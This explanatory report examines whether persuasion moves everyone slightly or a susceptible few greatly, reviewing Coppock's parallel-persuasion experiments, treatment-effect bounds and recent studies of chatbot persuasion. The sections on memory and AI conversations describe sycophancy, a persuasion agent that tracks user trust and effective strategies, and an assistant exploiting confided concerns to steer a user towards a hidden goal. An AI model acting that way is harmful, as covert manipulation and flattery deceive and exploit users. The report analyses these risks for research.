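# Whether Persuasion Affects People Uniformly or Is Concentrated Among a Susceptible Few

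## What uniform and concentrated persuasion mean

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe, prefer or do by communicating with them. Political scientists and psychologists have long studied it in experiments, mostly with written arguments and advertisements, and more recently with chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT. Both kinds of experiment raise the question of whether a message or chatbot that shifts opinion in a population moves nearly everyone a little, or moves a few people a great deal and leaves the rest where they were.

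Suppose a million people rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, then hear an argument for it. In the uniform case, everyone moves up one point. In the concentrated case, 20,000 people move up fifty points and the rest don't move. The average change is one point in both cases. If opinions are spread evenly along the scale, about 10,000 people in the uniform case cross the midpoint from disagreement to agreement. In the concentrated case all 20,000 cross it, because only people in the lower half have room to move up fifty points. These numbers are of the same order for a referendum, but the 10,000 were already within a point of the middle, while the 20,000 now hold a view far from their old one. If the claim is that a prescribed medicine is poison, the concentrated case could lead to 20,000 emergencies and the uniform case to few or none.

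*Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) illustrates this contrast more generally with four graphs that all have an average effect of 0.1. In one the effect is constant, in another it varies mildly, in a third it is positive for some people and negative for others, and in the last it is usually zero but large for a small subset. The last graph has a heavy tail, meaning that a small share of people accounts for a large share of the total effect. The invented concentrated case is an extreme example, in which 2 percent of the people account for all of the effect.

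### How researchers measure persuasion

The individual effect of a message is the difference it makes to one person. EGAP's *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About*, a guide for experimental researchers, illustrates the idea with aspirin. The pill's effect on one person is the headache she has after taking it minus the headache she would have had without it, and only one of those outcomes happens. The same is true of reading an argument, so nobody can observe an individual effect directly. Comparing a reader's opinion before and after does not solve the problem, because being asked the first time or hearing the day's news may have changed it.

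Researchers usually get around this with random assignment. In a survey experiment, they recruit participants, often online, and randomly assign some to receive the message (the treatment group) and others not to (the control group). The groups otherwise differ only by chance, so the difference between their mean answers afterwards estimates the message's average effect. Making the same comparison only among Republicans, or only among people under 30, estimates the average effect on that group.

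In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021), the political scientist Alexander Coppock describes an experiment he ran with Emily Ekins and David Kirby. The treatment group read a 1,000-word newspaper piece in which Senator Rand Paul argued for a flat tax of 14.5 percent, and the control group did not. Both groups then rated a flat tax on a seven-point scale. Among 860 people from the online labour market Mechanical Turk, the piece raised support by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 points for Democrats. Coppock calls it parallel persuasion when groups that disagree move in the same direction by about the same amount, though in this experiment Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats.

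Researchers report such effects in percentage points or standard deviations. A percentage point is one point on a 0–100 scale, or one percent of respondents, so a rise in support from 40 to 45 percent is five percentage points. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their mean, and dividing an effect by it lets readers compare experiments that used different scales. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a unit of this kind, Hedges' g, because one of its studies recorded how often quiz-takers complied with a persuader and another recorded policy support on a 101-point scale. Coppock counts an effect of about five percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation as small, roughly what an op-ed or a video advertisement achieves. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the one-point average effect in both invented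 populations is a thirtieth of a standard deviation, which many readers would dismiss.

Experimenters have good reasons to report only the average effect. Gelman and colleagues explain that randomization gives an unbiased estimate of it. Under reasonable assumptions, they say, estimating how an effect differs between groups takes 16 times as many participants as estimating the effect itself. They add that the average depends on who took part. A survey of 1,000 people from the concentrated population would include about twenty people who move, about ten of them in the treatment group. If only one person in 10,000 moved, the survey would most likely include none.

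In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) applied this logic to conversations with a chatbot. They recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, who rated political statements twice. Between the ratings, some talked with a language model instructed to argue for one side, some read a 200-word message that a model had written, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations ran from two to ten turns, with an average of seven turns and nine minutes. They moved opinion 2.94 points more than the message did with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 3.60 points more with its GPT-4.5.

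Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no such clear advantage. In two American studies, with 1,862 and 1,819 people, they compared control conditions with a generic message, a message adapted to the participant, a six-turn argument, and a six-turn "motivational interview" in which the model drew out the participant's own reasons for changing position. The treatments moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and conversation was not clearly more persuasive than the generic message. The studies could detect differences of two points or more, so small samples probably don't fully explain the result. The two teams also studied different countries and issues and used different models, and neither team's data can show which of these differences matters.

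When people converse with an AI model, each participant reads different words. Argyle and colleagues count this as a strength, because the results then don't depend on the quirks of one text. The experimenter holds the instruction to the model fixed, so "message" below means either a fixed text or such an instruction. Participants also help determine how long the conversation lasts, and so the dose. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people the same fee whether they stopped after two turns or continued to ten, and they doubt that many people would sustain long, demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

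### Four parts of one effect

The effect of message *m* on person *i* splits into four parts:

effect(*i*, *m*) = average + susceptibility(*i*) + strength(*m*) + fit(*i*, *m*)

The average is how far a typical message moves a typical person. Susceptibility is how much more or less than average a person moves, whatever the message. Strength is how much more or less than average a message moves people overall. Fit is the additional increase or decrease specific to a pairing of person and message.

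In this invented example, Ann and Ben each hear two arguments for the same policy. The table shows how many points each of them moves.

| | Cost argument | Fairness argument | Person's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Message's mean | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The overall average is 3 points. Ann's susceptibility is +2 and Ben's is −2. The strength of the cost argument is +1 and that of the fairness argument is −1. Without fit, the cost argument would move Ann by 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points. She moves 8, so the fit is +2. It would move Ben by 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 points, but he does not move, so the fit is −2.

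Now suppose that fit were zero everywhere. The cost argument would move Ann 6 points and Ben 2, and the fairness argument would move Ann 4 and Ben 0. Ann would still be much easier to persuade than Ben, but the cost argument would work better on both. Even a persuader who knew everything about them would gain nothing by adapting the message to each person. Evidence that adapting messages brings no gain therefore does not show that people are equally persuadable.

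Nobody can fill in such a table for real people, because each cell is an individual effect, so researchers estimate the parts from groups. They estimate strength by comparing versions of a message. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* reports that the differences between versions are small and vary a good deal from study to study. Fit can be estimated from the experiment in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, which used three kinds of GPT-4 messages: some suited to the reader's actual attributes, some suited to false ones, and the best message written without any such data. The first two kinds are written in much the same style, so the difference between their effects mostly reflects fit, though only with traits that the researchers recorded.

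### Tailoring, targeting and the two senses of susceptibility

Tailoring means changing the message to suit the person. When an AI system does this using data about the user, it is usually called personalization, and the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) discusses it under that heading. Targeting means choosing whom to address, whatever the message. A campaign that can afford only one letter should send Ann the cost argument, which is targeting. A campaign that sends Ann the cost argument and Ben the fairness argument is tailoring. The tailoring gain is the extra effect of giving each person their best message instead of giving everyone the single best one, and it depends on fit. Targeting can take advantage of susceptibility even when there is no fit.

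Many authors use these words more loosely. Druckman, in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, classifies studies by whether the source, the message or the setting matches the receiver, and matching a message to its receiver is tailoring in the sense used here. "Microtargeting" in the title of an experiment usually means tailoring too. This loose usage can mislead. *Persuasion for Good* (2019), an early project towards a personalized persuasion chatbot, reasoned that if the effects of persuasion strategies did not vary between people, the chatbot could ignore whom it was addressing. That is right about fit, but if people differed only in susceptibility, the chatbot could use one strategy on all of them and its operator would still care a great deal about whom it talked to.

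In this report, susceptibility means how far a person moves in response to a given amount of persuasion. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* uses the word differently, measuring susceptibility partly by how weakly people believe in climate change and partly by whether they agree more with misinformation than with accurate statements. Those measures describe a person's views before they see a message, so a committed denier could score as highly susceptible and yet barely move when shown another false claim.

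### Exposure

Exposure is how much persuasion a person receives, including what they seek out. Differences in exposure can produce a heavy tail of effects even among equally susceptible people. Suppose one conversation moves anyone by a tenth of a point and the effects add up. If 20,000 people each hold 500 conversations and everyone else holds none, each of the 20,000 moves fifty points and the rest do not move, which is exactly the concentrated case.

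The effects of repeated persuasion don't simply add up, because each one fades. In Coppock's experiments, average effects fell to between a third and a half of their original size within ten days, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month. Effects may therefore build up in someone who returns every day, but probably not in someone who returns twice a year. A survey experiment that gives everyone a single session cannot detect this difference, however many people take part.

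A person who asks whether persuasion is uniform may be asking whether some people change their views more than others regardless of the message, whether different people are persuaded by different arguments, or whether some people hear far more attempts to persuade them. Persuasion could be uniform in one of these senses but not in the others.

### Why memory in AI systems raises the stakes

A chatbot that remembers its users could act on every part of the split. *MERIT* (2026) describes a design for a persuasion agent that interacts with the same user repeatedly over several years. The agent's memory records past sessions, the user's current trust and receptiveness, which strategies worked, and how the user makes concessions. The record of trust and receptiveness is close to a running estimate of susceptibility, and the record of strategies is close to an estimate of fit. A one-off experiment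 that gives a model a few facts about each participant does not test this kind of system.

Memory can also induce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as bending the answer to a question that calls for a neutral, factual response towards a political stance or personal opinion stored from earlier conversations. Unlike a campaign message, a sycophantic chatbot doesn't push users in a fixed direction. If it moves half a million supporters of a policy five points further in favour and half a million opponents five points further against, average support stays the same even though everyone has moved. To detect this movement, researchers have to measure it relative to each user's starting view.

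*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how an AI assistant could manipulate a user over time. The user discusses a recurring personal conflict, the assistant keeps accepting the user's account of it, and later it exploits the concerns the user disclosed to steer the user towards a hidden goal. The paper does not treat persuasion alone as manipulation, because people can benefit from changing their minds for good reasons. Its warning signs are hidden alternatives, exploited confidences and concealed aims, which an evaluator can find only by following an exchange over time. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026), a study of long-term memory for AI agents, also warns that stored profiles could be used for psychological profiling or targeted manipulation. Neither paper estimates how often these possible harms occur.

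Both patterns appear in work on sycophancy. Public concern has centred on rare and severe cases, such as chatbots that reinforced delusions or suicidal thoughts. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports lasting effects on the median user, whom such cases do not affect. These effects are small for each person, but the paper argues that they could add up to something serious across hundreds of millions of users. Developers could look for these small effects in typical conversations, but to find the severe cases they would have to look for a few unusual users among millions.

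## Whether messages move different groups by similar amounts

Several theories in political psychology predict that the same argument about taxes will affect Republicans and Democrats differently. One is motivated reasoning, the idea that people interpret evidence to reach the conclusion they prefer. In some versions, an unwelcome argument causes backlash, moving people away from the position it supports. Festinger, Riecken and Schachter described an extreme case in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), their study of a cult whose predicted doomsday never came. They wrote that a believer who meets undeniable evidence against a belief will often emerge more convinced of it. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper claimed to have produced something similar in the laboratory by showing people research on capital punishment.

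Coppock's claim of parallel persuasion opposes this tradition. He and Guess reran the capital punishment experiment with a stronger design, and he reports that the polarization disappeared. He thinks earlier researchers confused disliking a message with resisting it. In his invented example, a conservative uncle lectures a progressive relative about the border at Thanksgiving dinner. Her liking for him falls from 90 to 8 on a 100-point scale, but her support for extra border security rises from 20 to 25. Her support for a border wall falls from 2 to 1, which is backlash, but Coppock attributes it to her learning what sort of person favours the wall rather than to the uncle's arguments.

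Coppock's hypothesis has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone. He concedes that this is "trivially easy" to refute, because one test showing a larger effect in one group would be enough, and a big enough experiment will nearly always find such a difference. The weak form is that backlash does not occur, meaning that no message moves one group towards its conclusion and another away from it. One test could refute this too, but none of the experiments in his book does. He grants that other researchers have reported backlash and that it has probably happened, but he does not regard it as the norm. Porter and Wood, whom he cites, tested more than fifty factual corrections of misinformation and found no backlash.

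He defends a claim between these two, that effects are about the same across groups. The weak form would be true even if a message moved one party by ten points and the other by a tenth of a point, and the strong form would be false even if the difference were too small for any campaign to notice. Whether his claim is true therefore depends partly on how far apart two effects can be and still count as about the same.

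### The flat-tax experiment

Coppock opens the book with the experiment on Senator Rand Paul's op-ed. He ran it on Mechanical Turk and again with policy professionals, including Washington staffers, journalists and lawyers. The table gives the average effect of reading the op-ed on the seven-point scale, with the standard error in brackets, which is how far an estimate typically strays from the true value by chance.

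| Sample | Republicans | Democrats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk (860 people) | 1.13 (0.20) | 0.54 (0.15) | 0.59 |
| Policy professionals (518 people) | 0.52 (0.25) | 0.29 (0.20) | 0.23 |

All four effects are in the direction of the op-ed, as the weak form predicts. The online difference is 0.59, with a standard error of about 0.25, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it, and the strong form fails in the book's opening example. The difference among professionals is 0.23, with a standard error of about 0.32, so it is compatible with both equal effects and a gap as large as the one online. The effect on Democratic professionals is one and a half times its standard error, so it could be zero.

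Coppock calls the effects qualitatively similar. *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023) is a written discussion of Coppock's book by five reviewers. In it, Vanderbilt political scientist John Sides asked whether persuasion is still parallel if one party moves two or three times as far as the other, or whether motivated reasoning is then holding one side back. He added that which party moves more matters politically, because an unequal response can narrow or widen the gap between the parties.

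The flat-tax op-ed widened the gap between the parties. In the online control group, Republicans supported the idea more than Democrats by a little more than one point. The op-ed moved Republicans 0.59 points further than Democrats, which increased the gap by about half. The ratio between the two effects also grew with time. When Coppock and his co-authors contacted the online participants again ten days later, 80 percent of the effect remained among Republicans and 58 percent among Democrats, or about 0.90 and 0.31 points, nearly a threefold difference.

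These results are parallel in that the op-ed did not backfire among Democrats, but the twofold difference matters for predicting whether the parties will grow further apart. That difference may also overstate how differently the parties weigh arguments, because the op-ed identified Paul as a Republican. Coppock thinks the effect came mostly from the argument, since Paul was contrasting his plan with those of other Republicans in a primary. But even a weak party signal would raise support among Republicans and lower it among Democrats, adding to the difference he found.

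### Evidence from many experiments

Coppock bases his case on 23 survey experiments. Some are his own work with colleagues, on the minimum wage, gun control and newspaper op-eds. He also reanalysed and reran five studies by other researchers, on subjects including the Patriot Act, immigration and free trade, and reanalysed five more, on subjects including drone strikes and income inequality. He compares effects between Republicans and Democrats, young and old, black and white, men and women, and people with more and less education. He reports that both groups in each comparison moved in the direction of the information by about the same amount.

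He also examines how messages' effects in one demographic group correlate with their effects in another. This shows, for example, whether the messages that work best on younger people also work best on older people. If they do, a campaign gains little from writing separate messages for the two age groups. But a high correlation doesn't establish that the groups are equally susceptible. If every message moved Republicans exactly twice as far as Democrats, the correlation between the parties would still be perfect.

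Another weakness of a collection like this is that each study has its own issue, participants and questionnaire, any of which could explain a difference between two studies. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, addressed this by running essentially the same experiment in 29 separate weeks of the 2016 American presidential campaign. Each week, the polling company YouGov supplied a nationally representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 people. Some watched one or two current campaign advertisements, and a control group watched an advertisement for car insurance. Everyone then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they intended to vote. The full set covered 49 advertisements, 59 experimental comparisons and 34,000 people.

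On average, an advertisement moved ratings of its target by 0.05 points in the intended direction, and vote intention by 0.7 percentage points. The effect on ratings was statistically significant, but the effect on vote intention was not. Democrats and Independents responded slightly more than Republicans, but the differences were smaller than their standard errors. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and people in battleground states responded about as much as people elsewhere.

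The spread of effects across experiments is the better test of uniformity. After allowing for sampling error, Coppock and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.07 points on the rating scale and 2 percentage points on vote intention. They call this spread small, which it is on a five-point scale, but it is larger than the average effect. An advertisement two standard deviations above the average would shift vote intention by 4.7 points, about seven times the average, which could decide a close race. The experiments could not establish that any such advertisement exists, because formal tests did not rule out that every advertisement had the same effect.

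The effects look less uniform when the researchers split the results by party and by whether people lived in a battleground state. Effects on candidate ratings then had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the test rejected equal effects (P = 0.0002). The corresponding test for vote intention did not reject them. The clearest difference was among Democrats, whom pro-Democratic advertisements moved by 0.106 points and pro-Republican ones by −0.026 points. The negative estimate is indistinguishable from zero (standard error 0.049), so it is not clear evidence of backlash. Advertisements from either side moved Republicans by similar amounts, roughly 0.04 to 0.05 points, with standard errors nearly as large.

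The same data may explain why earlier researchers believed that persuasion varies so much with circumstances. The statistically significant effects on candidate ratings were a large negative one in May and, in October, a large positive one and two other negative ones. If journals had published only those four, theorists could have devised explanations for why advertisements backfire in spring and succeed in autumn, although most of the week-to-week variation was sampling error. The study measured only the effect of adding one advertisement to a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands, and the researchers did not test whether effects depend on personality, moral values or interest in politics.

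### Why groups might respond alike

Coppock's explanation is conditional. Suppose that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Each person has a prior, which is the probability she gives to a claim beforehand, and a likelihood function, which is her view of how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Coppock imagines a sceptic who gives climate change a probability of 1 percent and then reads a report that the earth is warming. She believes scientists write such reports whatever the facts, so she puts the chance of the report at 99 percent if climate change is real and 98 percent if it is not. Her new probability is

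(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.99) = 0.0101

She has moved towards the report by a hundredth of a percentage point. If she had thought the report twice as likely in a world with climate change as in one without it, she would have ended at about 2 percent. How far she moves depends on how well she thinks the evidence distinguishes between the two worlds. Coppock infers from the similarity of effects across groups that, if people are Bayesians, they have similar likelihood functions. Partisans who disagree about a policy would then still broadly agree on how strongly a given fact or argument bears on it.

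He acknowledges that this explains less than it seems to. Priors and likelihood functions are subjective, so Bayes' rule is compatible with effects of any size in either direction. Someone who thinks NASA faked the moon landings can treat footage of a rocket launch as further evidence of the hoax without breaking the rule. A theorist could rule out such backlash by assuming that nobody considers evidence for a claim more likely if the claim is false. An experiment that found backlash would then count against that assumption but not against Bayes' rule itself.

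Andrew Little, another of the five critics, argued that Bayes' rule applies to beliefs that can be true or false, and that it isn't clear how to apply it to an attitude, such as support for a flat tax. He also doubted that motivated reasoning predicts backlash. In the models he has worked on, it usually weakens people's response to information instead of reversing it, which he suggested may be why partisans fail to converge. James Druckman added that Coppock neither measured nor manipulated people's motivations. If these critics are right, the experiments are good evidence against frequent backlash but don't show whether people reason impartially.

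### Floors and ceilings

People who give evidence the same weight can still move by different amounts on a survey scale if they start from different beliefs. Under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds on a claim by a fixed factor. If that factor is 1.5 for everyone, someone who began at 50 percent moves to 60, while someone who began at 10 percent moves to about 14, less than half as far. A twofold difference between groups with different starting points therefore doesn't prove that they processed the message differently.

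Coppock also discusses approval of George W. Bush, which rose after the attacks of September 11, 2001, from 30 to 81 percent among Democrats and from 88 to 98 percent among Republicans. The Democratic rise was about five times as large in percentage points. But Republicans had only 12 points left to gain, and Coppock notes that a critic might find their near-unanimity at least as impressive. The two changes are much closer in odds, which rose about tenfold among Democrats and nearly sevenfold among Republicans.

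This reasoning doesn't easily explain away the flat-tax result, because Democrats started lower on the scale than Republicans and so had more room to move up, yet they moved less. A floor effect could still explain the difference, since someone whose opposition is stronger than "strongly oppose" may soften a little and still give the same answer. That would be most likely among the policy professionals, where the parties in the control group were about 2.5 points apart.

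The argument is also a problem for Coppock's side, because if a researcher can attribute any unequal response to the scale, no unequal response counts against parallel persuasion. Choosing the scale before collecting the data would limit researchers' ability to do this.

### Conversations with AI

Unlike an op-ed or an advertisement, a chatbot answers each person's objections, so it could narrow or widen differences between groups. The most extensive recent comparison, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested AI against human persuaders. The researchers asked people to rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI model, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed something non-political. The human persuaders included members of the public, professional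 canvassers, and 56 elite debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

The AI moved people by about 14 points more than the control conversation. The elite debaters moved them by 8.3 points, or 9.7 after training against the AI, and randomly chosen members of the public by 4.7. Coppock's claim that persuasive effects are small, around five points, evidently does not extend to conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes with a model prompted to persuade. These effects did fade, as the ones Coppock studied did. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

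Hackenburg and colleagues divided their participants in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological characteristics, which gave 49 subgroups. The AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of them and ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. However, two groups can show the same lead and still respond differently to the AI. If an AI moved one group by 20 points and another by 10, while humans moved them by 14 and 4, its lead would be 6 points in both groups even though one was twice as responsive to it. Conversely, some of the variation in the lead must be sampling error, because the 49 estimates would differ even if the true lead were the same in every subgroup.

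The size of the lead clearly varied with two of the 14 characteristics, initial agreement and knowledge of the issue. The lead was 8.7 points for people whose initial agreement was at the 25th percentile and 3.7 points for those at the 75th. The researchers say this may partly reflect a ceiling, because people who already agree have less room to move. The lead was also 7.0 points for people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 for those who knew more. Of the people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48 percent ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader, depending on the type. Those figures are hard to reconcile with widespread backlash among opponents.

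The study also suggests that people were responding to the number of factual claims. The AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims in a typical conversation. When the researchers limited it to the message length and typing speed of a human debater, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. This fits Coppock's view that information moves people whatever their group. It fits less well with the idea that people share a sound sense of what counts as evidence, because inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

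Elections are a harder test because voters already have a side. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI models persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. That the same method worked in three political systems is some evidence that people respond to information in similar ways, but it does not show that the effects were equally large.

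In a 2024 study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had conspiracy believers talk with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to reject conspiracy beliefs, and other research in which it persuaded people to adopt them. If believers, who might seem the group most likely to resist persuasion, do respond to counter-evidence, then *When Prophecy Fails* is too pessimistic about them. Less reassuringly, the same openness lets a chatbot persuade people to adopt a conspiracy theory.

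The broadest comparison between countries is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had told to steer them towards one option and, in some conversations, to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. The control group read static cards that favoured one option. Afterwards participants could act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

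Results varied a good deal by subject. In finance, both versions of the AI did better than the cards at strengthening the views of people who leaned its way or were neutral, and at changing the minds of people who leaned the other way. In health, the AI without manipulative instructions strengthened existing leanings less often than the cards did, but the health cards were unusually effective. Because the comparison is with another persuasive message rather than no message, this result is not backlash in Coppock's sense.

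Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between countries on every outcome in every subject, and 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries were significant. They conclude that results from one region may not generalise to another. Their test does not establish this, because it combines the AI and control conditions and compares how often each outcome occurred in each country, not how much the AI changed it. Suppose 30 percent of Indian participants sign a petition after reading the control cards and 40 percent after talking to the AI, while in Britain the figures are 10 and 20 percent. The AI adds ten percentage points in both countries, but the combined signing rates differ widely.

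Part of the reported pattern looks like a difference of this kind. Indian participants were more likely to take actions on health and public policy, although their beliefs strengthened less often. A test of whether the AI's effect differs between countries would compare the AI's gain over the cards within each country.

### Party cues, forced exposure and diverging opinion

Coppock's claim covers facts and arguments but not what he calls group cues, which are messages about which groups support which positions. The exclusion makes sense because group cues can move people in opposite directions. Learning that congressional Republicans back a bill usually raises support for it among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats. Sides and Eunji Kim objected that most real political messages contain such cues, so the claim might describe only a small part of politics.

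Druckman replied that arguments still matter when cues are present, citing an experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) in which partisans were just as receptive to persuasive messages when their party's leader took the opposite side. Little suggested that cues may also stop having an effect once people know their party's position, since hearing it again tells them nothing new, whereas a persuader can keep finding new arguments.

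This problem could also affect AI models, which belong to no party, because users may form a view of their politics. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested ChatGPT in three-round conversations in which it tried to correct economic misconceptions, and found that a chatbot persuades less when people perceive it as politically biased. If members of one party came to see a chatbot as hostile, the same arguments might move them less than members of the other party, and the chatbot would be acting as a cue.

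Another objection is that survey experiments show arguments to people who might never have chosen to read them. Coppock responds by limiting his claim to what happens once someone has received the information. He attributes much of the existing disagreement between groups to the different cues and information they encounter, so he can accept that Republicans and Democrats with different news sources will diverge in their views even if they respond identically to any one article.

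This position is consistent, but it means that parallel responses in an experiment are weak evidence about whether groups will move together outside it. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about AI, noting that their participants had chosen to take part in paid studies and that people who would never agree to such conversations may respond differently. They add that the amount of digital content seen varies far more from person to person than persuasiveness varies from one item of content to another.

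Sides's strongest evidence was a Gallup chart of American opinion over time that showed the parties moving together on same-sex relationships and marijuana but diverging on many other issues. Coppock also cites both kinds of trend. Support for same-sex marriage rose between 2001 and 2017 in all 19 demographic groups that the Pew Research Center tracked, by 2.1 points a year among Democrats and 1.2 among Republicans. On abortion, the parties' average opinions were almost identical in the 1970s and 1980s and have moved apart ever since.

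Coppock gives three reasons for not treating such trends as tests of his hypothesis. Nobody knows which messages caused them, the groups may have received different messages, and each poll questions different people. The third reason matters for abortion because opponents may have become Republicans and supporters Democrats without anyone changing their mind about abortion. These reasons are sound, but they also weaken the same-sex marriage trend as evidence for parallel persuasion. Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, would solve the third problem but not the other two.

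## Why similar group averages do not show that individuals respond alike

The experiments described so far support the claim that groups, such as Republicans and Democrats or younger and older people, move about equally far on average when they receive the same message. They do not show that individuals respond about equally. In the concentrated case described at the start, 2 percent of people moved fifty points and nobody else moved. If those people were equally common among Republicans and Democrats, a researcher comparing the parties would find the same average change in both.

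Comparing group averages reveals differences in how individuals respond only if the people who respond are more common in one group than in another. *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (von Hippel and Schuetze, 2025) gives the example of lithium, which does nothing for about 99 percent of people but helps about two-thirds of the 1 percent who have bipolar disorder, sometimes saving their lives. In a trial on the general population, any two groups with similar rates of bipolar disorder would show about the same tiny average benefit. Researchers would find the people lithium helps only if they had recorded who had the disorder.

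The same problem occurs even in medical trials that record a good deal about each patient. *Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection* (Boileau, Zaki and colleagues, 2025) discusses two trials of cooling patients after cardiac arrest. Neither trial found a significant difference in average outcomes between target temperatures, and later searches found no subgroup that benefited. But the trials had not directly recorded how long patients waited for advanced life support, which may affect how they respond. Boileau and colleagues warn that doctors can mistake missing information of this kind for evidence that a treatment works equally well for everyone. Persuasion researchers who compare people by party, age and education run the same risk.

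### What a yes/no question can reveal

Because nobody can observe individual effects, the same results can fit very different patterns of effects. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of an A/B test, in which a company randomly shows users one of two versions of a product. If half of the users shown each version click, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have caused half of all users to click and stopped the other half from clicking. Testing more users would not show which happened, because both possibilities predict the same data.

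Suppose that in a persuasion experiment, 50 percent of the control group and 55 percent of the treatment group support a policy. Each person is one of four types, depending on whether they would support the policy with the message and without it. The table shows, in percent, the two most extreme mixtures of types that fit these results.

| Type of person | Nobody moves away | As many as possible move |
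|---|---|---|
| Supports either way | 50 | 5 |
| Persuaded by the message | 5 | 50 |
| Driven away by the message | 0 | 45 |
| Opposes either way | 45 | 0 |

In both columns, 50 percent of people would support the policy without the message and 55 percent with it. The share persuaded must exceed the share driven away by 5 points, but the results don't show how large either share is. The message may have persuaded as few as 5 percent of people, if it drove nobody away, or as many as 50 percent, if it drove away 45 percent.

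Kallus shows that recording relevant traits narrows this range. Suppose the researchers had asked for opinions beforehand and found that half the participants supported the policy and half opposed it. Among earlier supporters, 95 percent of the control group and 97 percent of the treatment group still support the policy. Among earlier opponents, 5 percent of the control group and 13 percent of the treatment group now support it. The overall results are still 50 and 55 percent. But the message can have driven away at most 3 percent of earlier supporters, because only 3 percent oppose the policy after receiving it. It can have driven away at most 5 percent of earlier opponents, because only 5 percent would have supported the policy without it. Averaged over the two halves, that is at most 4 percent of all participants, so the share persuaded is between 5 and 9 percent. The range shrinks to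 a single number only in special cases, such as when nobody in the control group gives the answer that the message argues for.

Even if researchers knew that a message had changed the answers of exactly 5 percent of people, they would not know whether those people were unusually persuadable. People's attitudes might form a bell curve, with everyone above the midpoint answering yes. If the message moved everyone up by an eighth of a standard deviation, only the roughly 5 percent of people just below the midpoint would change their answer. The message would have affected everyone equally, although 95 percent of people gave the answer they would have given anyway. The yes-or-no answers would look the same if the message had turned 5 percent of people from firm opponents into firm supporters and had no effect on the rest.

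A uniform shift in attitudes can also produce unequal changes in answers. In a group where 90 percent already support the policy, the same shift would raise support by only about 2 points, because fewer people are just below the dividing point. Coppock also notes this, and John Sides acknowledged it in the critics' discussion that Coppock and colleagues published, but still had doubts about unequal responses.

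### The persuasion rate

When half the audience already agrees with a message, a five-point rise in support understates how well it worked on the other half. Economists therefore often use the persuasion rate, which Jun and Lee (2022), in *Identifying the effect of persuasion*, define as the share of people who take an action after receiving a message, among those who would not have taken it otherwise. Here, the rate is the share persuaded divided by the 50 percent who would otherwise have opposed the policy. It is 10 percent if the message drove no supporters away, and could be as high as 100 percent if it did.

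Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, call this last condition the assumption of no backlash. Even if it fails, 10 percent is still a valid minimum. They also define a reverse rate, the share of those who acted as the message urged but would not have done so without it. In this example it is at least 5 out of 55, or 9 percent. They note that similar questions are common in lawsuits, where a court knows that someone acted and wants to know whether the person would have done so without a particular influence.

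In his experiments, Coppock found no group that moved away from a message, but this does not establish the assumption of no backlash, which requires that no individual moves away. If a message persuaded 20 percent of a group and drove away 15 percent, the group would still move five points in the intended direction.

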